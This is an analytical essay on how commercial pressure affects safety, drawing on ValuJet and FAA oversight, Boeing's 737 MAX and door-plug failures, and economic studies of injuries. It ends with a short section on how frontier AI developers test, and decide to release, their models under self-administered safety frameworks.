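On 14 February 1996 staff at FAA headquarters recommended that the agency consider recertifying ValuJet immediately, which would have made the airline show again that it was fit to fly. Their manager said he had handed the report to the deputy director of flight standards, who testified that he knew nothing about it. At a hearing in June, recorded in the House Subcommittee on Aviation's *Aviation Safety* (1996), Representative James Oberstar said he would have "hit the roof" if he had seen such a memo. The committee's chairman, Bud Shuster,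 relayed an allegation that the FAA assigned its least experienced inspectors to the least experienced airlines.

The FAA began a 120-day special inspection on 22 February. In the first week ValuJet had 132 maintenance delays, compared with about 44 a week in January. The aircraft can hardly have deteriorated that quickly, so staff had probably been letting faults pass.

### The February letter

On 29 February, after a series of mishaps that included two aircraft running off runways, the FAA's inspectors wrote to ValuJet's president that the airline did not appear to have "a structure in place to handle your rapid growth". They also listed its current aircraft and airports in its operating permissions. According to Ramon Lopez, who reported on the letter after the crash, ValuJet then needed FAA approval before adding any aircraft or route.

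Neither side disclosed the restriction at the time. ValuJet announced it would add 13 or 14 aircraft in 1996 instead of 18 to 24, and said it needed to "smooth out some rough edges" (Flight International, April 1996).

The crash came ten weeks after the letter. The NTSB approved of the restriction but thought it came too late, because ValuJet had already outgrown its ability to oversee its maintenance. The restriction was also fairly weak, since the FAA could still approve new aircraft. Between 26 April and 7 May it approved all three of the MD-80s at SabreTech. If the FAA had refused to approve any more aircraft that spring, SabreTech would have had less reason to hurry.

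Limiting new aircraft also does not improve the supervision of contractors an airline already uses. By 1 May the FAA had made 306 inspections under its special programme, none of them at SabreTech or ValuJet's other heavy maintenance contractors.

The FAA went much further after the crash. ValuJet, which then had 51 aircraft, stopped flying in June under an agreement with the agency. When it resumed on 30 September, it was allowed to use up to nine aircraft at first and six more within days. It also used fewer contractors and initially flew one configuration of the DC-9 instead of 11. These measures reduced the work that managers and inspectors had to supervise, whereas the February letter had only slowed the growth of that work. A regulator can also restrict a manufacturer's growth, as the FAA later did when it limited Boeing's output.

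### Are new airlines more dangerous?

Congress's audit office, the General Accounting Office (GAO), was studying new airlines before the crash. In the 1980s it had warned that the FAA was giving priority to certifying new airlines while existing ones had safety problems caused by rapid growth. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996) compared airlines in their first five years with older ones, using data from 1990 to 1994. The new airlines had 0.60 accidents per 100,000 departures, compared with 0.36 for the established ones.

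GAO cautioned that this did not show that new airlines were unsafe. Its definition of an accident covered everything from a fatal crash to a single broken bone, and the new airlines had only 13 accidents. Flight Safety Digest's *Report Says Lapses in Oversight of New Airlines Illustrate "Long-standing Problems"* (1997) gives the full counts, so readers can check how reliable the comparison is.

| Airlines | Departures | Accidents | Accidents per 100,000 departures |
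|---|---|---|---|
| New, large aircraft | 295,637 | 4 | 1.35 |
| Established, large aircraft | 33,539,748 | 102 | 0.30 |
| New commuter | 1,866,002 | 9 | 0.48 |
| Established commuter | 16,943,588 | 78 | 0.46 |

Commuter airlines, which mostly flew smaller aircraft, had more accidents per departure than large established airlines, and most of the new airlines' flights were commuter flights. If the new airlines had matched the established airlines' accident rate in each category, they would have had about 9.5 accidents. Assuming accidents are independent, they would still have had 13 or more by chance about one time in six, so the overall gap is weak evidence.

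The gap between new and established large airlines is harder to attribute to chance. At the established airlines' rate, the new ones would have had about 0.9 accidents on average, and the chance of four or more is only about 1.3%. Still, their four accidents are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.4 to 3.5 per 100,000 departures.

Incidents, such as engine malfunctions, are more common and so give a firmer comparison. New airlines had 8.1 per 100,000 departures, against 5.4 for established ones. The new airlines' rate was about the same as that of established ones in their first year, rose to 10.8 in the third, and then fell. FAA officials suggested to GAO that fleets had expanded faster than the airlines could train staff and maintain aircraft. This fits the pattern better than simple inexperience, which should have made the first year the worst. But GAO did not compare fast-growing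 airlines with slow-growing ones, and it named weak finances and contracting out as other possible explanations.

Earlier research was more reassuring. In a study cited by the Cato Institute, which favours deregulation, Adib Kanafani and Theodore Keeler found that new airlines had a higher accident rate than established ones between 1982 and 1985, but the difference was not statistically significant. The new airlines seemed, if anything, to spend more of their resources on maintenance.

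GAO also found that the FAA had inspected ValuJet about a third as often per departure as new large airlines in general, although ValuJet's incident rate was 40% above their average. GAO recommended closer monitoring of new airlines in their early years. By 2005 the FAA was using risk data to decide what to inspect at newer airlines, but it had not fully put this system into practice.

### Growth, outsourcing and the missing smoke detector

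Smoke detectors and extinguishers in the cargo hold would probably have saved Flight 592. The NTSB had recommended them for this type of hold in 1988, but the FAA had not required them. An extinguisher might not have put out such an intense fire, but the equipment would have warned the pilots sooner and slowed the flames, probably for long enough to land. The FAA also knew of five earlier fires started by oxygen generators, one of which destroyed an empty DC-10 in Chicago in 1986. The danger existed regardless of ValuJet's growth.

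Outsourcing helps to explain how the boxes reached the hold, since the people who packed them never learned of ValuJet's ban on hazardous cargo. The NTSB accepted that airlines can safely contract out maintenance if they supervise it properly. The Los Angeles Times reported that NTSB staff had at first listed ValuJet's failings only as contributing factors. The board made ValuJet's poor supervision one of the probable causes, along with SabreTech's handling of the generators and the missing fire protection. But doing the work in-house might not have prevented the mistake. ValuJet's own stations had been shipping hazardous materials improperly, according to an internal memo from November 1995, and the dispatcher on duty on the day of the crash believed that the airline could carry hazardous aircraft parts.

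Growth is not on the list of probable causes. The generators in the cargo came from aircraft that ValuJet had bought to expand its fleet, but a slow-growing airline could have bought the same jets, hired the same contractor and received the same boxes. The strongest argument for blaming growth is that it weakened several safeguards at once. ValuJet had too little supervision for the work it was contracting out, the FAA had too few inspectors to notice, and SabreTech was hurrying to deliver more aircraft to an airline that already had more than it could manage.

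## When the manufacturer checks its own work: Boeing's 737 MAX

ValuJet outgrew the government inspectors assigned to it. An aircraft manufacturer can overwhelm its regulator even without growing, because a new airliner involves far more technical decisions than a government office can check one by one. The FAA therefore lets a manufacturer's own employees approve some of the company's work, an arrangement called delegated certification.

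### Who the approvers work for

Boeing calls these employees authorized representatives. They check for the FAA that designs and systems comply with its rules, and some can also issue the certificate that clears an individual aircraft to fly. Boeing selects them, but since October 2021 FAA staff have had to approve or reject each new selection, according to the FAA's *Certification Reform Efforts*. Boeing still employs the representatives, so it controls the pay and promotion of the people who decide whether its designs comply.

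The main argument for delegation is that the FAA lacks the staff and expertise to do without it. In March 2019 its acting administrator, Daniel Elwell, told senators that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the certification work itself. Its whole aviation safety organisation has about 7,400 employees. The engineers who design a flight-control system also usually understand it better than an outsider. And flying has become much safer over the decades in which the FAA has delegated, though better equipment and training deserve much of the credit.

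The argument against is that a representative who raises a problem holds up a project that colleagues and managers want to finish.

### A new aircraft that had to fly like the old one

In December 2010 Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo, a version of its best-selling short-haul jet with more efficient engines. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX, the fourth generation of an aircraft the FAA first certified in 1967. Modifying the 737 was quicker and cheaper than designing a new aircraft, and airlines already had thousands of 737 pilots.

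The fullest account of what Boeing and the FAA knew is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Democratic staff wrote it after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records. They found that "tremendous financial pressure" to compete with the A320neo led Boeing to cut costs, stay on schedule and avoid slowing the production line.

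Boeing designed the MAX so that existing 737 pilots would need only "Level B" training, which they could do on a computer rather than in a simulator. This was much of the aircraft's appeal. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator sessions, so any new feature that changed how the aircraft handled could cost Boeing money.

One such feature was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and sat in a different place, which made the aircraft less stable in certain conditions. The MCAS software corrected for this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

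In the original design, MCAS worked only at high speed, needed two different kinds of sensor to agree, and could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016, after test flights revealed a similar handling problem at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped one of the two kinds of sensor, leaving only the angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the wing meets the air. The aircraft had one of these on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could cause it to push the nose down repeatedly.

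### What Boeing's employees knew

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several times when someone at Boeing had information that could have changed the outcome. A June 2013 email describes a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing function, the speed trim system, to avoid tougher certification requirements and extra pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan.

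In a simulator, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unintended MCAS activation, and found the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing did not share this result with the FAA or the airlines, and was not legally required to. It also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, a classification that would have brought more FAA scrutiny, and it left most pilots unaware that MCAS existed.

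In 2016 a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated MCAS activation and the effect of faulty sensor data. Both contributed to the crashes more than two years later. Boeing did not make adequate design changes in response, and the representative did not pass the concerns on to the FAA.

That episode partly supports delegation, because someone close to the design had spotted the danger, and an FAA engineer working from Boeing's summaries might well have missed it. But nothing ensured that the warning reached anyone outside Boeing.

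The FAA might not have acted on it anyway. The committee documented cases involving other Boeing designs in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request. In a draft survey of the FAA's safety staff from February 2020, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% thought it would not address safety concerns.

### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, who happened to be riding in the cockpit, recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut power to the stabilizer. The captain reported several warnings after landing but did not mention the switches.

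A different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta the next day. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the jet hit the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, a bad sensor reading set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after China, the EU and Canada had done so.

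Boeing could not reasonably count on every crew to diagnose, within seconds, a fault in a system it had not told them about. Some people blamed the airlines, because Lion Air had a poor safety record and the Denpasar crew had shown that pilots could save the aircraft. But that crew had a third pilot to help, and the captain who crashed the next day had more than 5,100 hours on 737s.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX's certification had complied with the rules. If true, this is not reassuring, because it means an honest and diligent representative could have approved the aircraft.

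Of the three commercial explanations for unsafe behaviour, competition fits the MAX's design best. Boeing's rival was selling a better product, and Boeing's customers did not want to pay for pilot training. The company wasn't close to bankruptcy or expanding too fast to train its engineers.

### Reforms since 2020

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Several changes the FAA has since made would have applied directly to MCAS. A manufacturer that modifies an existing type of large airliner must now list every new or changed system it knows of in one document at the start. Draft guidance from 2023 covers later changes that alter safety-critical information already submitted, as Boeing's 2016 redesign of MCAS did. Boards of independent specialists review projects for features whose failure could be catastrophic.

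Other changes protect the representatives. Since September 2022, manufacturers have had to investigate any allegation of interference with them and report the result to the FAA. Representatives may also speak to FAA officials at any time. This is an improvement, but the manufacturer still investigates the allegations and pays the representatives' salaries.

The FAA has also kept more of the work for itself. In August 2026, when it approved the MAX-7, a smaller version of the aircraft, the FAA (2026) said it had performed or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, pilot alerts and other safety-critical areas. The approval took almost a decade, partly because of design problems, including an engine anti-ice system that Boeing had to redesign. It's therefore hard to tell how much time the closer scrutiny added.

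### The missing bolts

Boeing's next serious accident began in the factory. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of the side of a new 737-9, a longer version of the MAX, as Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 climbed away from Portland, Oregon. The two seats nearest the hole were empty, and eight of the 177 people aboard had minor injuries.

The panel was a door plug, which fills an opening in the fuselage where a door could go. Four bolts keep it from sliding upward and off its fittings. According to the NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025), all four were missing when Boeing delivered the aircraft, and the plug gradually moved upward over a number of flights until it came free.

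On 1 September 2023, the day after the fuselage arrived, Boeing's staff in Renton, Washington, noticed five bad rivets next to the plug. Spirit AeroSystems, which had supplied the fuselage, was responsible for the repair. On 6 September a Spirit contractor recorded that he had replaced the rivets, but Boeing's quality staff found them "just painted over". (Spirit later said he had confused the aircraft with another one.) Spirit then argued that the rivets were acceptable, and Boeing disagreed. Meanwhile the aircraft kept moving down the production line, reaching the last of the ten positions by 17 September.

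Replacing the rivets meant opening the plug and taking out the bolts. Boeing's rules required a removal record, which would have listed the steps for putting everything back and called for a final inspection. On 17 September, someone wrote in the factory's message log that any removal needed a record first. The next morning, someone wrote there that a mechanic was opening the door. Nobody created a record, and the NTSB never established who opened the plug.

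The only member of the door team who had experience opening a plug was on leave that day and the next. Somebody closed the plug on the evening of 19 September, when nobody from the door team was on duty. A photograph workers exchanged that evening shows three of the four bolt positions, all empty. On 20 September an inspector signed off the job after checking that the rivet paperwork was complete. She did not look at the aircraft, where wall panels already covered the plug.

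### How the pace, the newcomers and the paperwork combined

Before 2018 Boeing built about 52 of its 737s a month. After the two crashes and then the pandemic, output fell below 10, and Boeing lost many of its longest-serving workers. In 2022 it set out to return to the old rate and hired many people who had never worked in manufacturing. The head of the 737 programme told the NTSB that a decade earlier about half the workforce had more than ten years' experience, and that the share had since fallen to 25% or 30%.

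ValuJet took on many newcomers because it was expanding. Boeing did so without getting bigger, so anyone who watched only for growth would have missed the influx there.

Boeing relied on experienced workers to train the rest on the job. That works for everyday tasks, but the Renton factory had records of opening door plugs on only six aircraft between the start of 2022 and the accident aircraft's arrival, or about one in a hundred at a rate of 30 aircraft a month. The four less experienced members of the door team whom the NTSB interviewed had each worked on 737 doors for under two years, and none had ever opened a plug.

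The written instructions were little help. The instruction on removing parts ran to more than 50 pages, and more of it covered when a record wasn't necessary than when one was. Boeing had revised it 11 times in ten years. A Boeing vice president explained that the company added clarifications whenever workers failed to follow it, which made it steadily more complicated.

Any one of these weaknesses might have been harmless on its own. A removal record would have triggered an inspection even if a beginner had opened the plug, and an experienced mechanic would probably have put the bolts back even without a record. If the aircraft had stayed where it was until Spirit fixed the rivets, nobody would have been finishing the interior around an open plug, and work on the plug could have waited for the one person who knew how to do it.

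The evidence that managers pushed people too hard is weaker. Several production workers told the NTSB that they felt pressure, but most did not consider it undue, and nobody described being pushed into work beyond their abilities. People may be guarded when they talk to accident investigators, and a few said they feared reprisals for reporting problems. Even without undue pressure from managers, the pace could do harm. Before each increase in output, Boeing checked whether it had enough parts and people, but it never formally assessed the risk of having so many inexperienced workers.

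### Why the FAA missed it

In June 2025 the NTSB found that the probable cause was Boeing's failure to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the removal process consistently. It also found that the FAA's ineffective oversight had contributed, and called for another independent review of Boeing's safety culture, following the expert panel's review in 2024.

The FAA had plenty of warning. Between 2018 and 2023 it handled 16 compliance problems involving the same instruction, nine of which Boeing had disclosed voluntarily. Yet in the year to September 2023, its auditors at Renton alleged 68 violations without mentioning the instruction. The agency usually destroyed its enforcement records five years after closing a case, so an inspector could not easily see that the problem went back a decade. When the aircraft was in the factory, five inspectors were responsible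 for all 737 production.

Delegation alone can't explain this accident, because the FAA itself gave the Alaska Airlines jet its final approval. In 2019 the agency had taken back from Boeing the job of issuing airworthiness certificates for new 737 MAXs. But an FAA inspector could not have checked for the bolts behind a wall panel, and the records didn't show that anyone had opened the plug. The bolts were in place on the rest of the 737-9 fleet when it was checked, so a random inspection would almost certainly have missed the one defective aircraft.

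### The limit on Boeing's output

After the accident, the FAA barred Boeing from building more than 38 of the 737 MAX a month. *Boeing focused on production, not new orders at Farnborough Airshow* (Catchpole and Shepardson, 2026) calls this limit unprecedented. It had little effect on production at first, because output in 2024 fell well below it anyway (Fortune, 2025). Its main effect was to give the FAA bargaining power, because Boeing wanted to build more. The agency raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, after its inspectors reviewed the production lines, and approved 47 in May 2026.

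The FAA also relied on six indicators. Boeing picked them from figures it already tracked and refined them with the agency's help. They measure the share of employees who are proficient, shortages of parts, hours spent correcting suppliers' defects, hours of rework per aircraft, jobs left unfinished when an aircraft leaves the factory, and defects found at the final certification stage. In Boeing's *737 ‘off and rolling’ toward higher production rate, CEO says* (2026), the chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, called the indicators "very positive".

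These indicators are much better evidence than a count of accidents, because unfinished work, rework and inexperience all played a part in the door-plug failure. But the figures depend on what workers write down, and nobody recorded the most dangerous step in September 2023. Managers also have a new reason to want the indicators to look good, now that they affect how many aircraft Boeing can sell. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict that some effort goes into improving the figures rather than the work they measure, which is a good reason for the FAA to keep its own inspectors on the factory floor.

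Boeing has also changed how it works. Before moving an aircraft to the next position with key jobs unfinished, staff must now assess the risk and make a plan to deal with it. New members of the door team must do each listed task ten times under supervision. If Boeing follows the first rule even when it is behind schedule, that will be stronger evidence of improvement than Ortberg's statements to investors.

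The FAA is cautiously returning some authority to Boeing. In early 2026, according to AirInsight's *737 MAX*, the agency began to let Boeing's representatives issue more of the certificates for individual aircraft. Airways' *Wing Output Slows Boeing's Bid to Stabilize 737 MAX* reports that Boeing has taken longer than it expected to stabilize production at 47 aircraft a month because wing production has lagged. Its next target, for 2027, is 52 a month, the rate it was trying to regain when it hired many beginners in 2022.

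## What studies of many firms show about money and safety

Case studies of disasters leave out the firms that grew quickly, borrowed heavily or cut costs and had no accident. To find out whether commercial pressure raises risk, researchers have to compare many firms, with and without accidents.

Most of these studies count ordinary workplace injuries, because many American employers have to record them and there are enough to compare.

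### Profit forecasts and the analysts who make them

Stock-market analysts publish forecasts of companies' profits, and investors punish companies that fall short. eBay's share price fell 22% when the company missed the forecast for the last quarter of 2004 by one cent a share. Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, examined whether managers neglect safety when they are trying to meet these forecasts. They used 35,350 injury records, each covering one workplace for one year, from 868 firms. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the main US regulator of workplace safety, had collected the records from the workplaces.

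Injury rates were about 12% higher at firms that met the forecast or just beat it than at firms that missed it or beat it comfortably. About one worker in 24 was hurt in the first group, compared with one in 27 in the second, according to OHS Insider's *New study finds efforts meet financial benchmarks may undermine safety*.

This pattern is hard to explain without pressure to meet forecasts. Injuries peak at firms that met or narrowly beat their forecasts, where a little extra effort makes the most difference. If bad management caused both low profits and injuries, the peak should have been at firms that missed their forecasts, and if injuries came from being busy, it should have been at firms that beat them easily. Suppose the bus company has shareholders, and in December its profit is heading for a penny a share below the forecast. Cancelling a training day and asking the mechanics to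 work late might close the gap. Those measures wouldn't be enough if the company were 50p short, and it wouldn't need them if it were 50p ahead.

Caskey and Ozel also found signs of both shortcuts. Among firms that met or just beat the forecast, injuries were higher where managers had cut discretionary spending, which includes training, and where each employee produced more. The link was weaker in highly unionised industries, in states where injuries raise employers' insurance costs more, and at firms with many government contracts, which they can lose over a poor safety record. They suggest in *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), a summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, that these conditions make the cost of injuries harder for managers to overlook.

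The main weakness is that nobody assigned firms to these groups at random. Managers determined to hit a forecast may also be careless in other ways. The grouping also creates a bias in the other direction, because it counts firms that cut corners but still missed their forecasts as not under pressure. The sample leaves out regulated industries, so it provides little direct evidence about reactors or airliners.

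The analysts who create this pressure may also make workplaces safer. Bradley, Mao and Zhang (2018), in *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?*, used 31,336 OSHA records from 1,856 firms between 2002 and 2011. In their simplest comparison, firms at the 75th percentile of analyst coverage had 1.27 fewer injuries a year per 100 full-time workers than firms at the 25th percentile, a difference equal to 16% of the average injury rate. The link shrank in some versions of the analysis that accounted for lasting differences between firms, workplaces or industries, but it did not disappear.

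Safer firms might simply attract more analysts, so Bradley and colleagues looked at 16 closures and mergers of brokerage firms, which made analysts drop companies for reasons unrelated to the companies themselves. Injury rates at the affected workplaces rose by 33% relative to similar workplaces. This is better evidence of cause and effect, but the number is suspiciously large. A company typically loses about one analyst after a closure or merger, and it's odd that this would change injury rates by twice the whole difference between thinly and widely followed firms.

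The two findings are consistent. Bradley and colleagues also found more injuries at firms that met or just beat their forecasts, and the benefit of having more analysts remained after they allowed for this. Analysts ask about safety on calls with managers, and firms with more analysts are more likely to tie executives' pay to safety. Those executives can still be tempted to cut training when earnings are a cent short of the forecast.

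### Debt, cash and airline profits

A firm may also spend less on safety because it is short of money. *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (Cohn and Wardlaw, 2016) compared 43,721 yearly injury records from workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed firms, mostly by following the same workplace over time. When a firm's debt rose by 22% of its assets (one standard deviation), injuries the next year were 5.6% higher. Injuries serious enough to keep someone off work rose slightly more. Injuries did not predict later debt, so the accidents probably weren't causing the borrowing.

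Cohn and Wardlaw then looked at three events that changed how much cash some firms had:

- In 2004 Congress let companies bring foreign profits home at a tax rate of 5.25% instead of 35%.
- In 2007 and 2008 credit dried up, which hurt firms with a lot of debt about to fall due.
- Oil prices rose and fell, which changed how much money oil companies had for their other businesses.

Injuries fell when firms gained cash and rose when they lost it. The estimates imply that a large increase in cash flow, worth about 15% of a firm's assets, would cut injuries by 8% to 12%. None of the three tests is very strong alone. The oil test covered only 19 companies, and the two groups of workplaces in the credit crisis test were already following different trends before the crisis. But the three events were unrelated, so the tests are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

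When a firm breaks the terms of a loan, its lenders gain power over how it is run. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) reports that workplace safety worsens after lenders step in and attributes the decline to cost-cutting.

The best evidence on profits and accidents in a high-risk technology comes from airlines. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose (1990) studied 35 large American airlines over the years 1957 to 1986. She counted accidents that involved a death, a serious injury or substantial damage to an aircraft, and compared each airline's yearly count with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax, as a share of revenue) the year before.

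Rose's model treats the expected number of accidents as the number of departures multiplied by exp(*Xβ*), where *X* contains the margin and other things that affect risk, such as flight length and whether the airline flew in Alaska. The coefficient on the margin was −0.969, which means that a margin 7.6 percentage points higher goes with about 7.4% fewer accidents. The standard error was 0.537, so the data are compatible with anything from about 14% fewer accidents to very slightly more.

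The link between profits and safety became larger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years. The link is therefore probably not just a result of some airlines having managers who were good at both. It seemed strongest at the smaller airlines, and the largest showed no clear effect, though the differences between the groups could be due to chance. Rose suggests that the FAA may watch the largest airlines more closely, or that those airlines may find it easier to raise money.

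Rose's finding that profitable airlines had fewer accidents supports half of the prediction that a profitable, growing airline should be safer than a struggling one of the same size. Rose did not test whether growing airlines had fewer accidents. The study is also old, and it leaves out commuter airlines, which were even smaller.

### Changes of owner

*Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found that injuries fell after buyouts. Cohn and Wardlaw's results would suggest a rise, because private-equity firms usually buy companies with a lot of borrowed money. The study covered 244 buyouts of listed American companies between 1997 and 2007, and compared the companies' workplaces with others of similar size in the same industry. Injuries per employee fell by 11% to 15% from the four years before a buyout to the four years after. OSHA's surprise inspections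 also found fewer violations, so the new owners weren't just hiding injuries.

Debt still seemed to matter, because injuries fell less after buyouts that used more of it, but something else must have outweighed its effect. Executives told Cohn and colleagues that the new owners collected more information, monitored work more closely and concentrated on the main business. Another possible explanation is that managers no longer had to worry about quarterly forecasts, but Cohn and colleagues call this speculative. The study's biggest weakness is that buyers may choose companies that were about to improve anyway.

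Injuries fell most after buyouts of companies that many analysts had followed, which fits poorly with the idea that analysts protect workers. A company that leaves the stock market generally loses its analysts, so here losing them went with fewer injuries, whereas after the brokerage closures it went with more. Perhaps a buyout replaces the analysts with an owner who watches more closely, while nobody takes their place after a brokerage closure.

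Research on stock-market listing is just as divided. *Is Public Equity Deadly?* (Gilje and Wittry, 2021) followed 4,257 American coal mines, some of which passed between private and listed owners. Under listed owners, output per hour of mining rose by 13%. Violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%, and deaths rose too, but there was no sign of an increase in the violations most likely to cause one. These increases were concentrated in years when coal prices were falling. Gilje and Wittry think managers of listed firms push harder in such years because distant shareholders can't tell bad luck from bad management. Listing wasn't random, though, and only 68 of the 1,411 owners were ever listed.

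Liang, Qi and colleagues (2022), in *Does Sunlight Kill Germs?*, report fewer injuries in listed firms than in comparable private ones, and attribute this to closer attention from journalists and regulators. When local newspapers closed, injuries rose more at the listed firms. Both results could be true if publicity reduces the injuries that outsiders notice while listed mines take more chances with hazards that rarely hurt anyone. This is a guess, since the studies also cover different firms and use different measures.

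Evidence from nuclear power is closer to the catastrophes people worry about. From the late 1990s, American utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to compete on the price of electricity. Regulators had previously set prices to cover a utility's costs, so critics expected the new owners to cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared the reactors that were sold with those that weren't, before and after the sales, and found that safety improved while output rose. The sold plants had fewer fires, fewer serious enforcement actions, less radiation exposure for workers and fewer "initiating events", which are mostly unplanned shutdowns.

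Hausman's explanation is that a reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so an owner who sells power at market prices loses a lot of profit each day it is idle. The threat of that loss encourages safety only if a strict regulator can close an unsafe plant. It may fail to do so at a plant that is about to close for good, because the owner has little future profit to protect.

The improvement itself is in doubt. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, corrected what they considered errors in the data and method of this research and found a much smaller effect on initiating events. The effect was no longer statistically significant when they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. Even in Lei and Tsai's results, the plants didn't visibly get worse, which is evidence against the view that competition always harms safety.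 But a profit-seeking owner would want to reduce shutdowns anyway, so they're a poor guide to risks that don't interrupt production.

### When business is booming

A boom gives a firm more money for safety and more reason to hurry. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, set out the two effects in a simple model. A mine chooses its output *q* and its safety equipment *E* to maximise

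*pq* − *κA*(*q*, *T*(*q*), *E*) − *RE*

Here *p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents, *κ* is what each accident costs the firm, *T* is safety training and *R* is the cost of financing a unit of equipment. Training takes miners away from production, so *T* falls as *q* rises. A higher price makes the mine produce more, which increases accidents both directly and by reducing training. But it also improves the firm's credit, which lowers *R* and lets the firm buy more equipment. The model doesn't determine which effect is bigger.

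Charles and colleagues matched quarterly records from American metal mines between 1983 and 2015 with world metal prices, which no single mine can influence. A 10% price rise led to about 1.5% more injuries per full-time worker and 1.3% more safety violations. Longer hours and newly hired miners did not fully explain the increase.

Charles and colleagues then looked at how injuries at a mine changed when the price rose for a different metal that its owner produced at another mine. The owner had more cash, but the first mine had no new reason to speed up, and its injuries fell. This is probably the neatest result in the literature, because it separates the effect of money from the effect of hurry and explains why Rose, and Cohn and Wardlaw, found that money improves safety while other economists have found more injuries in economic booms. The study's main limitation is that it covers one unusual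 industry and mostly short-term changes.

It is also only indirect evidence on rapid growth. The same 10% price rise increased a mine's employment by about 2.3%, whereas ValuJet more than doubled its fleet in 17 months. None of these studies isolates the effect of fast-growing sales. Cohn and Wardlaw mention growth only as an alternative explanation for their results, since a fast-growing firm may both be short of cash and have many overworked, inexperienced employees.

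Lack of money has the most support of the three commercial explanations for unsafe behaviour. Heavy debt and thin airline margins are both associated with more harm. Growth seems dangerous when it gives people a reason to hurry, but the cash it brings in should help. Competition has the weakest support, at least where a regulator can shut a plant down. Closer scrutiny by analysts, journalists or a new owner is usually associated with fewer injuries, but it can have the opposite effect when the people watching care mostly about the next profit figure.

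### From sprained backs to explosions

Nearly all of this evidence concerns injuries, most commonly sprains, bruises and cuts from falls, overexertion and contact with objects. Counting disasters would be better, but there are too few. Suppose pressure raised an airline's rate of fatal accidents by 12%, the increase Caskey and Ozel found for injuries. At Reason's figure of one fatal accident per million departures, researchers would need more than a billion departures in each of two groups of airlines to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance threshold. To detect the same increase in injuries, they would need about 30,000 workers in each group for a year.

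Rose faced this problem, since the average airline in the sample had a fatal accident about once in six years. Rose therefore combined fatal and non-fatal accidents, assuming that the same process produces both. That is reasonable in aviation, because whether anyone dies when an aircraft runs off a runway can depend on what is beyond it. Fatal accidents alone were also linked to low profits, though with a wide margin of error.

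The assumption is much weaker for a refinery or a reactor. Handrails and lifting equipment prevent many injuries but don't stop a pressure vessel from bursting. BP's Texas City refinery had a low injury rate before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005. In the coal mines that Gilje and Wittry studied, the extra violations involved unlikely accidents, so a manager who watched only the common hazards would have missed the change.

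The size of an effect on injuries also can't be used to estimate the effect on major accidents. If a budget cut makes each of three independent layers of defence 12% more likely to fail, the chance that all three fail together rises by 40%, but if the cut affects only handrails and gloves, the chance of an explosion doesn't change. The chance of an explosion could even rise while injuries fall. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model suggests how, because an executive whose bonus depends on the injury rate has a reason to move money from testing relief valves to preventing falls.

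Injury studies are still useful evidence about managers. They show that many firms spend less on safety, or work less carefully, when money is short or a target is close, even though injuries are frequent enough for managers to see the effects within a year or two. The same managers would probably be no more careful with hazards whose effects they may never see.

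## Testing, staffing and release decisions at AI developers

Frontier AI developers are too few and too young for studies like these. The evidence about them comes from their own documents, press reports and employees who have quit. Most of it concerns OpenAI, which has lost several safety researchers and published a detailed account of its most serious incident.

### From training run to release

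A developer first trains a model on a very large amount of text. It then usually applies reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and behaviour that earns a high score becomes more likely. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as hacking, and for misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with the developer's intentions. They add safeguards and write a safety report, often called a system card. The developer then decides whether to release the model.

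Each large developer has a safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendation, and a committee of the board oversees them. OpenAI may not release a model with a "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. If a model reaches the more dangerous "Critical" level, OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

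Barkett and colleagues point out that the developer defines these tests, runs them and enforces the results. They compare this with Boeing's approval of its own designs, although Boeing's representatives were at least acting for a regulator that could refuse approval.

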